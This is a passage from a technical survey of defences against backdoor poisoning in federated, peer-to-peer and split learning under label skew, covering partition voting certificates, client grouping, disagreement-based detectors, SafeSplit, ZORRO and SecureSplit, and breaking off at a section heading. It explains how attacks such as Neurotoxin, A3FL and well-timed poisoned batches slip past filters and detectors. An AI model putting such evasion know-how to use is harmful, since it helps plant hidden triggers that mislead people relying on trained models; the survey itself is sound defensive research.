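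The model also uses distance to measure how strong a backdoor is, but distance is only a rough measure. Some parameters affect the backdoor more than others, so two updates at the same distance can do very different amounts of harm. A server that chose $a$ and $b$ by testing one attack might fail to stop another that does more harm within the same distance.

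## Voting and comparison among models trained on separate parts of the data

Most of the defences described so far produce one shared model, so a poisoned update that gets past them can affect every prediction. A server can instead train a separate model on each part of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Poison in one part then changes at most one vote, and the server doesn't have to identify which part is malicious. This protects a prediction as long as the winning class has a clear lead, but label skew can remove that lead even without an attack.

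### Deep partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, consider an owner who holds all the training data but suspects that some of it is poisoned. The owner proceeds in three steps:

1. Assign each example to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
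2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples, so that the same part always gives the same model.
3. For a new input, count the models that predict each class and return the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote. Altering an image counts as a removal and an addition, so it can change two parts and two votes.

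Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ on input $x$. In the worst case, each poisoned part takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction cannot change if the number of poisoned parts is at most

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

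Poisoning up to $\bar\rho(x)$ parts of the data cannot change the vote on an input $x$. The number $\bar\rho(x)$ is half the gap in votes between the top two classes, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the gap if the rival would win a tie. This guarantee covers any kind of poison and applies to inputs with or without a trigger. If the observed votes come from models that may already be poisoned, clean models would have given the same answer as long as no more than $\bar\rho(x)$ parts contain poison, but the owner still has to guess how many do.

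With MNIST split into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, the vote was correct for 95.9% of test images. For half of the test images, it was guaranteed to stay correct if up to 448 training images were added or removed. With 3,000 parts, accuracy fell to 93.4% and the guarantee rose to 509 images, although the individual models were right only 49.5% of the time. The vote can still be correct with such weak models because their errors are spread over many classes.

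The guarantee is much weaker on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, accuracy was 70.2%, and for half of the test set the guarantee held against up to nine poisoned images. An attacker who poisons 1% of the training set controls 500. Both figures were lower with 250 parts, because each model had too little data.

### Thirty parts and a picture of a mountain

Suppose the owner of the Intel scenes divides them at random into 30 parts, each with about 810 images, including some 135 mountains. For a new picture of a mountain, 27 models vote "mountain" and three vote "glacier". The gap is 24 votes, so if ties go to "mountain", the prediction survives up to 12 poisoned parts, which could at worst produce a 15–15 tie. If ties instead go to the class that comes first alphabetically, "glacier" wins the tie and the limit is 11.

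Now suppose that each part holds two of the six classes, so only ten parts contain mountains. The other 20 models have not been trained on mountains, and those trained on glaciers will often mistake a snowy peak for a glacier. The result might be nine votes for "mountain", eight for "glacier" and 13 for the other four classes. The correct class still wins, but a single poisoned part could reverse the result, so the certificate is zero even without an attack.

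Even in the best case, with all ten models trained on mountains right and the other 20 votes spread evenly over the five wrong classes, the vote would be 10 to 4, which tolerates only three poisoned parts. With random parts, a unanimous vote tolerates up to 15. Training each model better would not close this gap, because the 20 other models have no mountains to learn from.

Random assignment avoids the problem because the hash is almost unrelated to the class, so every part receives a mixture of all six classes. A federated server cannot assign examples this way because the data must stay with their owners.

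Besides privacy, another obstacle is that Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers only a limited number of poisoned examples, and one malicious client can hold thousands. If a malicious client's 4,050 images were hashed one by one, some would land in every part, and the attacker could then influence all 30 votes. A federated vote therefore has to keep each client's data together, which also preserves the skew.

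### Voting over groups of clients

The server can still choose which clients train together. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many models, each on a random subset of $k$ of the $n$ clients. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of possible subsets that contain at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The prediction is safe if the winning label's lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice the share of subsets that contain a malicious client. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and subsets of ten, about 18% of subsets contain a malicious client, so the lead must exceed about 37 percentage points. Training a model on every possible subset would take far too long, so the server uses a sample of subsets, typically 500, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

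*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a simpler version that hashes each client's user ID to assign it to exactly one group. One malicious client then affects only one vote, and the certificate is the same as Levine and Feizi's, with clients in place of examples. Attackers cannot choose their group, because user IDs are fixed at registration. If each group uses plain averaging, the server needs only the group's total update, so this defence could in principle work with secure aggregation. In a group of two clients, though, the total would do little to hide each client's update.

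Both papers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and for which the guarantee covers $m$ malicious clients. No attack by $m$ clients can push accuracy below this figure. The certified accuracy of a single averaged model falls to zero with one malicious client.

Both papers create label skew by giving each client a main digit that makes up a share $q$ of its data, so $q = 0.1$ is IID. In the 2022 experiments, 100 of 1,000 clients were malicious and the server formed 500 groups. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% with IID data and about 74% at $q = 0.5$. The 2021 method reached 83% at $q = 0.9$, but with only ten malicious clients.

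The figure at $q = 0.9$ can be this high, despite the mountain example, because each vote comes from ten clients instead of one. A random subset of ten includes at least one client whose main digit is 7 about 65% of the time, and the other clients have a few 7s as well. The groups therefore differ much less than individual clients do.

Cao and colleagues also calculated certified accuracy on images with a backdoor trigger. It was similar to that on ordinary images, because a small trigger rarely changes the prediction of a model trained without poison.

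### Mixing clients on purpose

Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, tested a split much closer to the mountain example. They gave each of 100 clients two digits, with 20 clients for each of five pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Their method forms groups in which the clients are as different as possible:

1. Every client trains the same initial model for one pass over its data and sends the update.
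2. The server clusters the updates to infer which clients hold the same classes.
3. It builds each group by taking one client from each cluster.
4. Each group trains its own model, using SCAFFOLD to limit client drift, and the models vote.

Label skew helps here because it makes the clusters easy to find. Nakada and colleagues compared this method with random groups and with groups of clients that all hold the same two digits, using 20 groups in each case. The table gives the results on MNIST with 50 training images per client.

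| Grouping | Accuracy without attackers | Malicious clients tolerated with certified accuracy above 80% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.2% | 5 | 9 |
| Random | 89.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Similar clients together | 26.7% | none | none |

Random and mixed groups are almost equally accurate when there is no attack, so measuring accuracy without one does not reveal how fragile the random groups are. A random group of five clients lacks a given digit about a third of the time, and groups that lack it cast wrong votes that narrow the winning margin. With mixed groups, most votes were unanimous. Twenty votes can tolerate at most nine malicious clients for any digit except 0.

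Tied votes would explain the poor result for similar clients. Each pair of digits has four groups, which tend to agree with one another. A picture of a 7 might get four votes for "7" and four for one digit from each of the other pairs. The tie goes to the lowest number, so the ensemble would label every image 0 or 1 and be right about 20% of the time, not far from the measured 26.7%.

Severe skew also limits how many groups are useful. Nakada and colleagues summarised each setting by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients. For mixed groups on MNIST, with 500 images per client, the area was 419 with ten groups, 853 with 20 and 220 with 50. Ten groups provide too few votes, while with 50, each group has only two clients and can cover at most four of the ten digits.

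Severe skew therefore weakens the vote even when the grouping is perfect. Every group needs at least five clients to cover all the digits, so ten malicious clients in separate groups control half of the 20 votes. At the 30% share of malicious clients used by Ye and colleagues, about 83% of random five-client groups would contain at least one. Cao and colleagues could tolerate 100 malicious clients out of 1,000 with groups of about two, because each client held some of every digit.

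Nakada and colleagues also ran a real backdoor attack in which malicious clients enlarged their updates to dominate their group's average. With one to three malicious clients, a single shared model gave the attacker's answer almost every time. On MNIST, mixed groups reduced attack success by about 15% compared with random groups when six clients were malicious, and by about 50% when eight were. With ten or eleven, mixed groups were sometimes worse. The researchers placed attackers in separate mixed groups, whereas hashing put some of them together.

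The certificate for mixed groups has a gap that the certificate for hashed groups does not. It holds only if a malicious client affects only its own group, but the grouping depends on the updates that clients send. An attacker who sends a misleading first update might change the clusters and therefore the membership of many groups. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence the clusters, but the certificate does not account for this. Clustering can also fail without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, it failed in one of ten trials at two of the four dataset sizes, producing 25 groups instead of 20. Certified accuracy fell in those trials but stayed above that of random groups.

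### Letting models abstain

Another remedy is to discard votes from models that do not recognise the class. *FedCC* (2026), a method for skewed data, lets clients label unfamiliar images "unknown". When each client had data from one CIFAR-10 class, it reached 67.3% accuracy, while the other methods tested reached at most 12.7%.

In the mountain example, perfect abstention would leave only the ten models trained on mountains. If they voted nine to one and ties went to "mountain", the result would withstand four poisoned parts. That is better than zero but well below 12, because fewer honest votes would be left to outweigh the attacker's. If only one honest client held a class, two malicious clients would be enough to outvote it.

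Weighting votes by confidence is risky. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that combinations of separately trained models can become fragile under severe skew, and that weights based on each model's uncertainty sometimes gave the best accuracy. But an attacker can train a model to be confident in the wrong answer. The certificate would also need a new proof, because the existing one assumes that every model has an equal vote.

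### Disagreement as a sign of a backdoor

A defender can look for a poisoned model by checking where models disagree, instead of trying to outvote it. This works well when the models should be nearly identical. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays cloud providers to train a model. The customer sends several providers the same data, starting model and instructions, has them train briefly, then measures how differently the returned models behave. Models from honest providers form a tight cluster. When half of the providers were malicious, each using its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

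The method assumes that honest models differ only because of randomness in training, and the customer can reduce these differences by shortening the stretch of training. Shortening it would not help if each provider had a different part of the data. In the scene example, honest clients' updates already conflicted after one step.

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) needs only two providers, again with the same data. It searches for a trigger that makes the two models' internal activity differ as much as possible, then trains both models a little further on clean data. If the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, it classifies the model as backdoored. In six tests, the search alone wrongly flagged 10–30% of clean models, and the extra training reduced this to zero.

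For one image network, the similarity of the deepest layer measured was 0.87 between clean models and 0.43 when one had a backdoor. Elhussein and colleagues found that label skew also makes the later layers of clean models diverge. Low similarity between models trained on different parts of the data could therefore be due to either a backdoor or label skew.

Several federated detectors face this problem. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) searches for inputs on which clients' models give different answers. It only speculates that poisoning causes deeper differences than the clients' data do. *FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) compares the activity of neurons in clients' models on synthetic inputs, and reports reducing attack success to 10% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 20 and 30 clients. *Runtime Backdoor Detection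 for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports that the missed-detection rate of Spectral, a detector used for comparison, rose to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on a text dataset when the data were non-IID.

*Coward* (2025) favours active tests to make detection depend less on how similar the clients are. In these tests, the server deliberately changes the model it sends out and measures how each client's training affects that change. But *Coward* finds that biased data can still mislead existing versions of these tests.

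### Separating a missing class from a backdoor

Suppose a picture shows a mountain with a yellow sticker, and one group's model labels it "glacier" while most others label it "mountain". The model may contain a backdoor, or its group may have no mountain images. Testing whether the picture is unusual would not show which explanation is right. An ordinary mountain is also unusual to a model trained without any, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that triggered inputs can overlap substantially with clean ones.

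A more useful probe compares the same mountains with and without the suspected trigger $g$:

$$D = \Pr[f(x \oplus g) = \text{glacier}] - \Pr[f(x) = \text{glacier}].$$

A model trained without mountain pictures might predict "glacier" 80% of the time with or without the sticker, so $D$ is close to zero. A backdoored model might do so 95% of the time with the sticker and 5% without it, which gives $D = 0.9$. The server needs some clean mountain pictures and a candidate trigger, and a search like Wang and colleagues' could supply the trigger. The probe is less informative if the trigger is a natural feature such as snow, because snow also makes a model with no backdoor and no mountain data more likely to predict "glacier".

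Further training on clean data can help, but Wang and colleagues' rule would need a change. A model whose training data lacked mountains would also stop answering "glacier" after training on some, and the rule could wrongly count this improvement as the removal of a backdoor. The server should therefore also track the model's errors on ordinary mountains. If those errors fall just as much, missing data is the more likely explanation.

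The server could also move a suspected client to a different group and train again. Errors caused by a lack of mountains in the old group's data should disappear if the new group's data has some, while a persistent attacker's backdoor should appear in the new group's model. But an attacker who behaves honestly after the move would look innocent, so the server should also retrain the old group's model without that client.

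## Training without a central server, and split learning

The votes and comparisons in the previous section need a central server to form the groups and count the votes. Peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised federated learning, has no such server. Clients exchange models directly, and each must decide for itself which others to trust.

### Averaging with neighbours

The clients form a network in which each communicates only with its neighbours. As Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe it, client $i$ first trains its model on its own data and sends the resulting model $w_i^{t+1/2}$ to its neighbours. It then combines that model with theirs:

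$$w_i^{t+1} = \lambda\, w_i^{t+1/2} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AGG}\{w_j^{t+1/2} : j \in N_i\}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours, AGG is the plain mean or a robust rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the client gives its own model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ten neighbours and the plain mean, each neighbour gets 5% of the weight. Each client ends training with its own model, so a backdoor can be present in only some of the models.

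A client's neighbours may not be typical of the network. Suppose three of 20 clients are malicious and each client has ten random neighbours. Malicious clients make up 15% of the network, but about one in eight honest clients has all three as neighbours, so 30% of its neighbours are malicious.

Honest clients also pass a backdoor on. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model its strength at each client, $s(t)$, much as epidemiologists model an infection:

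$$s(t+1) = (I-\Lambda)\,W\,s(t) + u .$$

Multiplying by the mixing weights $W$ spreads the backdoor one step through the network. $\Lambda$ holds the fraction that each client's own training erases per round, and $u$ is what the attackers add. The model is a linear simplification, but it predicts that contamination is worst near the source. *Your Neighbors Know* found this pattern with one attacker among 16 clients on non-IID CIFAR-10, where attack success exceeded 60% on average and 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours. Under label skew, the erasure rates probably differ between clients, since a client without stop signs has no data to correct a backdoor on stop signs.

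### A client's own model as the reference

In some peer-to-peer defences, each client checks its neighbours' models against its own. In BALANCE, by Fang and colleagues, a client accepts a neighbour's model only if its direction and length are close to those of the client's model. In UBAR, a client keeps the neighbours' models closest to its own, then drops those that do badly on its data. In both methods, an attacker can't override the client's model by controlling most of its neighbours, but that model reflects the skew in the client's data.

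If all four clients in the scene example start from the same model and take one step, the output biases of any two honest clients will be 1 apart, in units of the step size. The malicious client's biases will be 0.48 from those of the client with buildings and streets, and 0.66 from those of the other two. The attacker would therefore be closer to each honest client than either of the other honest clients is.

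A fixed limit on distance is also hard to choose when nobody knows how far apart honest clients will be. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark published in August 2026, replace BALANCE's limit with one that adapts. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance from client $i$ to neighbour $j$, and $\sigma$ the median absolute deviation of these distances, meaning the median of how far each lies from their median. The limit in round $t$ is

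$$\tau_t = \min\big(\mathrm{median}_j(d_{ij}) + \sigma,\ \tau_{t-1}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma\,\sigma\,h(t)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $h(t)$ depends on the round.

If a client has five neighbours at distances 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, the median is 6 and $\sigma$ is 1. Before the other adjustments, the limit is therefore 7, and the client rejects only the last neighbour. The rule allows for a more varied neighbourhood by raising the limit. If the distances are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, the median is still 6 but $\sigma$ is 3, so the limit is 9.

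It can exclude honest clients in two ways. When distances are spread evenly around their median, a quarter of them exceed the median plus $\sigma$, so the client rejects about a quarter of its neighbours even if nobody is malicious. The limit also can't rise between rounds. That prevents attackers from loosening it gradually, but an honest neighbour whose model drifts away later may stay excluded.

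### Thirteen defences on the same network

Bouchiha and colleagues tested 13 defences, eight of them from server-based training. Their default network had 20 clients with ten neighbours each. Three clients (15%) were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their data. The non-IID data came from a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$. Unlike in federated averaging, clients started from different random models, which increases the distance between honest clients' models even on IID data.

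The main comparison tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, while A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger. The table averages the six results for each defence. Each result is the attack success rate (%) at the worst-affected honest client, so a high figure does not necessarily mean that the backdoor reached every client.

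| Defence | IID | Non-IID | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 23.8 | 70.7 | 46.9 |
| MMAD (Multi-metrics) | 24.2 | 66.9 | 42.7 |
| DFL-Dual | 23.7 | 56.5 | 32.8 |
| FLAME | 27.9 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| UBAR | 30.0 | 43.1 | 13.1 |
| BALANCE | 45.5 | 57.6 | 12.1 |
| Adaptive BALANCE | 29.0 | 40.4 | 11.4 |
| Norm clipping | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.6 |

The three defences that work best on IID data lose the most effectiveness on non-IID data. All three rely on honest models being similar or tightly clustered. Norm clipping, which only limits the length of updates, loses almost no effectiveness, but it was not a good defence on IID data either.

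Multi-Krum's decline is most striking on traffic signs, where A3FL's success rate rose from 4.9% to 85.1% when the data was non-IID. With plain averaging in the same setting, the rate was 58.4%, so Multi-Krum was worse than no defence. MMAD and DFL-Dual were also worse, at about 80%, probably because all three defences dropped honest neighbours with different data, which gave the attackers a larger share of the average.

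Bouchiha and colleagues call FLAME and adaptive BALANCE the most consistent defences, with mean attack success of 0.341 and 0.347 over both kinds of data. But FLAME's individual results average 0.362, which would put adaptive BALANCE slightly ahead. Neither is safe, since on CIFAR-10 the IBA attack succeeded at least 67% of the time against every defence, even with IID data. On IID traffic signs, six of the defences held IBA to 10% or less, so attack success depends on the task as well as the skew.

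Training settings also affect how well defences work. With A3FL on non-IID traffic signs, FLAME let through 10% when clients made one pass over their data per round, 36% with five passes and 48% with ten, which is consistent with client drift. Adaptive BALANCE let through 7% at the default batch size of 32, but 58% at 16 and 23% at 48, so the default makes it look stronger than the other sizes tested do.

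Attack length may matter just as much. In a separate test of A3FL on traffic signs, MMAD kept attack success at 6% or below for every $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1, whereas attack success was 80% in the main comparison. The main attack lasted 30 rounds, while related tests in the same appendix used short attacks, including one of six rounds.

### The shape of the network

A direct comparison suggests that removing the server is enough to weaken a defence. On HAR, a dataset of human activities recorded by phone sensors, a defence called SPP held the Neurotoxin attack's success rate to roughly 20% with a server, but the rate reached almost 100% without one. Bouchiha and colleagues say this is because each client has too few neighbours for reliable statistics, and because its own model gradually absorbs the backdoor, after which malicious models look normal by comparison.

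They then varied the network, again with Neurotoxin on HAR. Without a defence, attack success peaked at 98% on a ring and at 65% on a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each. Each client on a ring has two neighbours, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ a malicious neighbour supplies a quarter of a client's new model, compared with a twentieth when there are ten neighbours. Attack success peaked at 88–95% on three kinds of irregular network, whose shortcuts spread models quickly.

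Only adaptive BALANCE and UBAR removed the backdoor on all six networks. The trimmed mean removed it immediately on five but never on the sixth, a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones. Norm clipping removed it on the ring after 24 rounds but failed on the networks with shortcuts. A defence that works on one network may therefore fail on another with the same clients and data.

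UBAR is robust but loses accuracy on non-IID data. On traffic signs under Neurotoxin, the lowest accuracy among its honest clients fell from 92.9% with IID data to 79.5% with non-IID data. For adaptive BALANCE, it fell from 94.1% to 92.9%. Each UBAR client tests its neighbours' models on its own images, and a good model trained on other classes can easily fail that test.

### Asking the sender's other neighbours

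A client with few neighbours can still get a second opinion, because a malicious client sends its model to several others. ARGUS, the detector that *Your Neighbors Know* introduced in May 2026, uses this in three steps:

1. For each class, the client searches for a small patch that makes the received model give that class as its answer. It flags the model if a patch works too often on its own images.
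2. It asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a patch too, and compares the shapes and positions of the patches.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar patch. After repeated rejections it cuts off the sender for good.

Label skew causes many false alarms in the search for triggers. A model trained mostly on streets is biased towards predicting "street", so a random-looking patch may be enough to produce that label. Because each neighbour searches with its own images, these false patches tend to differ from one neighbour to the next, whereas a planted trigger leads them all to roughly the same patch.

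The main tests had 16 clients with three neighbours each, and two attackers who shared a square trigger in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, the results in per cent were:

| Defence | Accuracy, $\alpha=0.5$ | Attack success, $\alpha=0.5$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=0.25$ | Attack success, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 72.4 | 35.3 | 78.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 47.4 | 15.1 | 41.5 | 17.8 |
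| ARGUS | 53.3 | 1.7 | 45.6 | 6.9 |
| Perfect knowledge of the attackers | 54.7 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 0.1 |

When clients did not consult their neighbours, they rejected 43.5% of all models on IID data and 82% at $\alpha = 0.25$. Attack success was close to zero, but at $\alpha = 0.25$ accuracy was 13 percentage points below that of a defence with perfect knowledge. Consulting neighbours reduced the rejections at $\alpha = 0.25$ to 14%, about the share of models that came from attackers.

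ARGUS is one of the few defences that distinguish skew from poison by a property other than distance. However, it depends on the trigger being a compact patch and can't handle a natural one such as green cars. Each client also needs enough honest neighbours. With three neighbours per client, only two others can confirm a suspicion. The attackers ignored the models they received, which preserved their backdoor but made their models drift away from everyone else's. ARGUS was not tested against A3FL or IBA in these comparisons, so its figures can't be compared with those for adaptive BALANCE.

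### Taking turns in split learning

Split learning keeps the server but divides the model itself, so that a phone can help to train a network too large for it to run. In the U-shaped version, the client holds the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and the server holds everything between them (the backbone). With ResNet-18, a common image network, the client has only about 0.1% of the parameters. One training step works as follows:

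1. The client passes its images through the head and sends the resulting features to the server.
2. The server passes them through the backbone and returns the output.
3. The client applies the tail and computes the loss, using labels that never leave the device.
4. The gradients travel back along the same path, and each side updates its own layers.

Clients train in turn, each passing the head and tail of its model to the next, which continues training from there. Because they start from different models, two clients with identical data produce different updates.

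Label skew makes this much worse. Suppose one client takes the ten local steps of the drift example on buildings and streets. If the next client also holds buildings and streets, the gradient of its output biases has a length of only 0.12. If the next client holds forests and mountains, the length is 0.90, because it has to reverse the previous client's updates. The malicious client's gradient would have a length of 0.37, between those of the two honest clients. Honest clients' gradients therefore differ because of the training order as well as their data.

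### Rolling back to an earlier model

In *SafeSplit*, by Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, the server checks the backbone after every turn. It stores the backbones from the last $N$ turns, where $N$ is the number of clients, and gives each two scores. One compares the low-frequency components of its update with those of the other updates, as FreqFed does. The other measures how sharply the parameters change direction from one turn to the next. A backbone passes if both of its scores are among the lowest $N/2+1$. If the newest backbone fails, the server reverts to the most recent one that passes, and the next client starts from there.

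Unlike removing the attacker at the end of the round, a rollback prevents honest clients from building on a poisoned model. The scores still assume that most clients behave alike. Rieger and colleagues argue that honest updates are similar on IID data and at right angles on non-IID data, whereas a backdoor contradicts what the model has learned. But updates from honest clients with different classes can also contradict each other, as the cosines of −0.5 in the scene example show. If eight of ten clients are honest, at least two of those eight fail at any time, because only six backbones can pass each score. A client with rare classes might repeatedly lose its turn.

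Non-IID here means a main-label split, in which the IID rate is the share of a client's data that comes from the whole dataset. The tests on CIFAR-10 had ten clients, two of them malicious, and a backdoor that turned cars in front of striped backgrounds into birds. Figures are percentages:

| IID rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
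|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| 0.8 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| 0.6 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 |

Versions of Krum and FreqFed adapted to split learning failed to stop the attack at a rate of 0.6. This is still mild skew, since with ten classes the average total variation distance from the whole dataset is 0.36, compared with 0.46 for the Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$.

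### Making clients check themselves

The server in SafeSplit never sees the model's head or tail, so ZORRO has the clients check those parts themselves. Each client receives the three most trusted recent models, trains a fourth, and scores all four by the total magnitude of the low-frequency components in their updates. It drops the model with the highest score and recommends the one with the lowest to the next client. To keep training moving, the client multiplies the newest model's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest model's by 0.7.

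A malicious client has reason to skip the check, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that the client computed the scores correctly but reveals nothing about the parameters. The next client and the server both verify it.

The check measures size instead of agreement with a majority, so it needs no assumption about how many clients are malicious. But size is a doubtful signal under label skew. In the example above, the forest client's update is more than twice as long as the attacker's, and it would still be longer with the 0.7 discount.

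The reported results show no such failure. *ZORRO* uses the same main-label split but tests greater skew, up to a rate of 0.4, which corresponds to a distance of 0.54. At that rate, attack success was 2.8%, compared with 58.4% without a defence. Accuracy was only 36%, but a hypothetical defence given the identity of every attacker did no better, so the low accuracy came from the skew. Training normally began from a model already trained for three rounds without attackers, which makes a later backdoor easier to notice. A separate start-up procedure is meant to replace these three rounds.

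### When clients hold different features

In another form of split learning, clients hold different information about the same examples. One company might know a customer's income and another the customer's repayment record, while the server has the labels. Each client turns its part into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the server combines the embeddings to make a prediction. Clients work in parallel, so the order in which they train no longer matters.

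In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) define non-IID for this setting by the overlap $\rho$ between clients' features. Clients share all their features at $\rho = 1$ and none at $\rho = 0$, the default. With the scenes, four clients at $\rho = 0$ might each hold a different quarter of every photograph. They would all have the same mixture of classes, so a test at $\rho = 0$ contains no label skew, although Dou and colleagues call it the most extreme non-IID case.

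Their defence filters examples, not clients. It compresses the combined embeddings to two dimensions, then expands them again in a way that exaggerates differences. It finds the median embedding and the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains half of the examples, and keeps everything within

$$R\left(1 + \frac{1}{1.5+\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the variance of the embeddings. More variance means a tighter filter. The reasoning is that poison increases variance, but a varied set of honest examples would do so too, and the filter might then discard rare classes.

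With four clients, one of them malicious, and 1% of embeddings poisoned, the defence reduced attack success from 43–94% to 2–9% across five attacks and four image datasets. Dou and colleagues report that the defence stayed effective as they varied $\rho$.

They also applied their method to the U-shaped setting and retested SafeSplit there, with ten clients and the attack from SafeSplit's original evaluation. Against SafeSplit, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 23% on MNIST. Rieger and colleagues had reported 0% on both, and the description of the retest does not explain the difference. Against SecureSplit, the attack succeeded 4% and 5% of the time.

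SecureSplit's result is also puzzling. SafeSplit's default attack poisons 75% of a malicious client's data. If the retest used the same share and the server filtered each client's embeddings as they arrived, most of a malicious client's examples would have been poisoned, and the filter should have kept the poisoned ones.

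## Why studies disagree, and how to test a defence on non-IID data

Results also conflict for defences other than SafeSplit. Researchers even disagree about whether skew helps or hinders attackers. Some found that it makes backdoors harder to plant, but in many of the tests described so far, it made defences fail. Both can be true, because skew can weaken a backdoor attack on an undefended model and weaken the defences against that attack even more.

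### Tests in which skew weakened the backdoor

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, ran an early test of skew without any defence. They used handwritten characters from FEMNIST, photographs from CIFAR-10 and tweets labelled positive or negative, and controlled the skew by limiting the number of classes per client. Half the clients in each round were malicious and added a trigger to half the examples in every batch. The researchers ran the experiment ten times at each level of skew, giving the malicious clients different data each time.

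The median attack success rate fell as skew increased, and the results varied more between runs. Zawad and colleagues suggest that a client with few classes overfits to the features of those classes, which then outweigh the trigger. They first took this to mean that skew helps defenders, but they changed their view after further tests.

One reason was the timing of the poisoned examples. Malicious clients usually spread them evenly over their local batches. On FEMNIST, the attack worked better when they put the same number into the last five of ten batches, probably because less clean training followed to overwrite the trigger. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with 80% fewer poisoned examples. The advantage over even spreading grew with skew, so a well-timed attack weakened much less as skew increased.

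The attackers' own data also mattered, often more than the number of attackers or poisoned examples. Attacks worked better when the malicious clients' class mixture resembled that of the whole dataset. Zawad and colleagues measured the resemblance with the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the malicious data and $E_i$ its frequency in the whole dataset. Using class shares for the six scene types, the distance is 0 for a malicious client with equal amounts of every class and 2 for one with only two classes.

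This complicates the first result, because the malicious clients were ordinary clients picked at random, so raising the skew also made their data less representative. Part of the fall in attack success may therefore come from the attackers' data rather than the honest clients'. An attacker who can collect a balanced set of public images would avoid this problem.

In *FedLSG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also found weaker backdoors on non-IID data, but in graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. The model classifies nodes, and the trigger is a small group of extra nodes. In the non-IID version, an algorithm divided each graph into densely connected communities and gave different communities to different clients. Of the 20 clients, 60% were malicious.

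Their defence, FedLSG, describes edges and clients' behaviour in words, asks a language model how suspicious they look, and combines the answers with fixed rules to reduce the weight of suspicious edges and clients. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| Attack and dataset | No defence, IID | No defence, non-IID | FedLSG, IID | FedLSG, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, Citeseer | 48.6 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
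| UGBA, Pubmed | 99.8 | 95.2 | 8.8 | 42.3 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 90.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, Ogb-arxiv | 99.9 | 95.4 | 38.4 | 30.2 |

Without a defence, all four backdoors were slightly weaker on non-IID data, although the difference on Citeseer is too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that clients with similar data absorb a poisoned update more easily, and conclude that IID data are the harder case for a defence. Their Pubmed result is evidence against this conclusion, because the defended model was almost five times as vulnerable on non-IID data (42.3%) as on IID data (8.8%). Their main results give 32.3% for the same non-IID case, which is still far above the IID figure.

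### Backdoor strength and defence effect

Let $S_0$ be the attack success rate without a defence and $S_D$ the rate with defence $D$, for the same attack on the same data. The effect of the defence is

$$R = S_0 - S_D .$$

On Pubmed, skew lowered $S_0$ by 4.6 percentage points and $R$ from 91.0 to 52.9 points, so $S_D$ rose by 33.5 points. Skew would therefore appear to help the defender in a study that measured only $S_0$, but the attacker in one that measured only $S_D$.

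A low $S_D$ also doesn't show that a defence works if the attack fails without the defence. When Dao and colleagues ran the distributed attack on FEMNIST with plain averaging, it succeeded 0.2% of the time, so every defence they tested in that setting looked almost perfect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the SBA attack never succeeded on the two largest graphs, with or without a defence.

### The same defences on IID and non-IID data

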